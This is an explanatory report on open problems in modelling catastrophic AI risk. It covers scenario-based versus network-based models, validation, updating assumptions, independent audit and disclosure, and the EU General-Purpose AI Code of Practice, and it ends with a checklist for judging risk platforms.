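*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) sets out many of the questions that builders of such models still have to answer. It draws on a workshop of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. It mainly covers misuse of AI for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, along with some kinds of loss of control.

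They compare SaferAI's scenario-based method with the threshold-setting network described earlier. The authors include developers of both methods, so this isn't an outside assessment.

| | Scenario-based method | Network-based method |
|---|---|---|
| What it models | Selected attacks, step by step | The wider system of attackers, AI capabilities and defences |
| Main result | Expected damage per year, with a range | Probability that risk crosses a set limit |
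| Suitable use | Finding the steps where a defence would help most | Deciding when to require a pause or an audit |
| Main difficulty | The selected attacks may cover only part of the risk | Feedback loops, large probability tables and scarce data |

Jackson and colleagues report an emerging consensus at the workshop that the field will need several models, partly because different decisions need different ones. They also think agreement between models on the ranking of policies may matter more than the accuracy of any one estimate. Two models could produce very different estimates of annual damage but the same ranking, with policy A helping more than B, and B more than C.

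They also suggest averaging the models' results, and cite weather forecasting, where each model's weight reflects how well it predicts. Weather forecasters can check their models every day, but modelers could weight a catastrophe model only by how well it predicts ordinary events.

The experts also warned that many current methods may give only a lower bound on risk, because they cover only some of the possible scenarios. Suppose a regulator's limit is 5%. If the estimated risk from the covered scenarios is 6%, and that estimate is right, the system exceeds the limit. But an estimate of 2% doesn't show that the system is within the limit, since the missing scenarios could add another 4%.

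Jackson and colleagues consider lower bounds on risk good enough for comparing policies, but missing scenarios can also change how policies rank. Suppose policy A cuts the modelled risk from 2% to 1% by driving attackers to a method outside the model, while policy B cuts it to 1.5% without this side effect. B may then be the better policy, because the model leaves out the risk that A adds.

### Validation and tracking assumptions

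Jackson and colleagues ask what standard of validation would be both achievable and sufficient when the catastrophe has never happened. The workshop produced only two partial answers.

A modeller can check whether a model is stable by using Shapley values, which divide a result among the inputs that produced it. The model is stable if the same inputs remain the most important when different experts supply the numbers. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a stable model may still misrepresent the world.

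Researchers can also test individual parts of a model by experiment. For example, a model might assume that an AI system raises a novice's chance of completing one step of a cyberattack from 10% to 30%. Researchers could give the system to half of a group of novices and compare how often each half completes the step. With 100 people in each half, the trial would almost certainly detect a difference of that size. It would not measure how many novices want to attack anyone.

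Assumptions can also become false after a model is finished. Jackson and colleagues propose recording the evidence for each assumption and how confident the modellers are in it, then monitoring incident databases, intelligence reports and records of how people use AI systems. The experts generally agreed that important changes, such as a much more capable AI system or a new kind of attack, should trigger an update, and that updating on a fixed schedule alone was not enough. For example, the October 2025 setting of SaferAI's networks was soon out of date.

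A platform could link this record to its policy rankings. If the treaty is the better choice only while the sprint model has a probability below 40%, evidence of a secret sprint should trigger a review of both the model and the treaty.

### Independent evaluation and disclosure

The experts wanted the people who advise AI developers to be separate from those who audit them. Some thought developers should produce the basic risk models, and outside evaluators should challenge or extend them using independent information. This separation would avoid conflicts of interest like the one in the evaluation of Senturion, where two of the four authors were executives of the company behind the software.

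They also supported tiered disclosure, in which the public sees the main findings and trusted technical bodies see the detailed scenarios and parameters. This would keep a model of a biological attack from becoming a guide to carrying one out. But secrecy makes errors harder to find, as the attempt to rebuild Bueno de Mesquita's model showed. At least one independent body should therefore have the complete code and inputs and be able to run the model.

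Some experts liked the example of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which compares the results of independently built models. They also noted that its need for consensus exposes it to pressure from governments that prefer conservative estimates of risk. An equivalent body for AI would face similar pressure from AI companies.

### The European Union's requirement

Under the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission released in July 2025, companies with the most advanced models already agree to use "at least state-of-the-art risk modelling methods", according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act.

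The Code defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research, governance and technology that goes beyond best practice, but it doesn't name any modelling method that qualifies. It also lets companies express their estimates in words. If one company reported a full probability distribution and another called the risk "moderate", a regulator could hardly compare the two.

In *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management*, Eder, Oueslati and colleagues (2026) point out that neither the Act nor the Code explains how to decide which measures qualify. They propose three criteria: companies must be able to use the method, its benefits must justify its burden, and independent experts must be able to check it. The Future Society, in a summary of the proposal published under the same title (2026), recommends that the EU's AI Office keep a register of qualifying measures.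 A platform combining all three methods would have trouble meeting the first criterion today because no system of this kind has been published.

Under the Code's reporting rules, a company must explain before releasing a model why it considers the risks acceptable, and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. Catastrophe platforms should likewise state the foreseeable conditions under which each policy they recommend would no longer be justified.

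### A checklist for judging a platform

| Part | What to ask | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Endpoint | What exactly counts as the catastrophe, and by what date? | Two people could disagree about whether it happened in the same simulated run |
| Structure | Which actors, causes and feedback loops does the model leave out? | It treats related inputs as independent; ten inputs already form 45 pairs |
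| Sources of numbers | Which numbers come from data, which from experts, and which are placeholders? | Language models supplied estimates of AI risk that nobody compared with human judgements |
| Coupling | Do the joined models agree on time steps, evidence and what each variable means? | Each team tested only its own model |
| Tests | Has the platform predicted unseen events better than a simple rule? | The only evidence is a good fit to the past |
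| Alternative models | Does the ranking of policies survive a change of structure, and if not, what reverses it? | The builders publish only an average, or all the models share the same assumptions |
| Maintenance | Who updates the platform, what triggers an update, and who audits it? | The builders audit their own work, or funding ends when the first version is finished |
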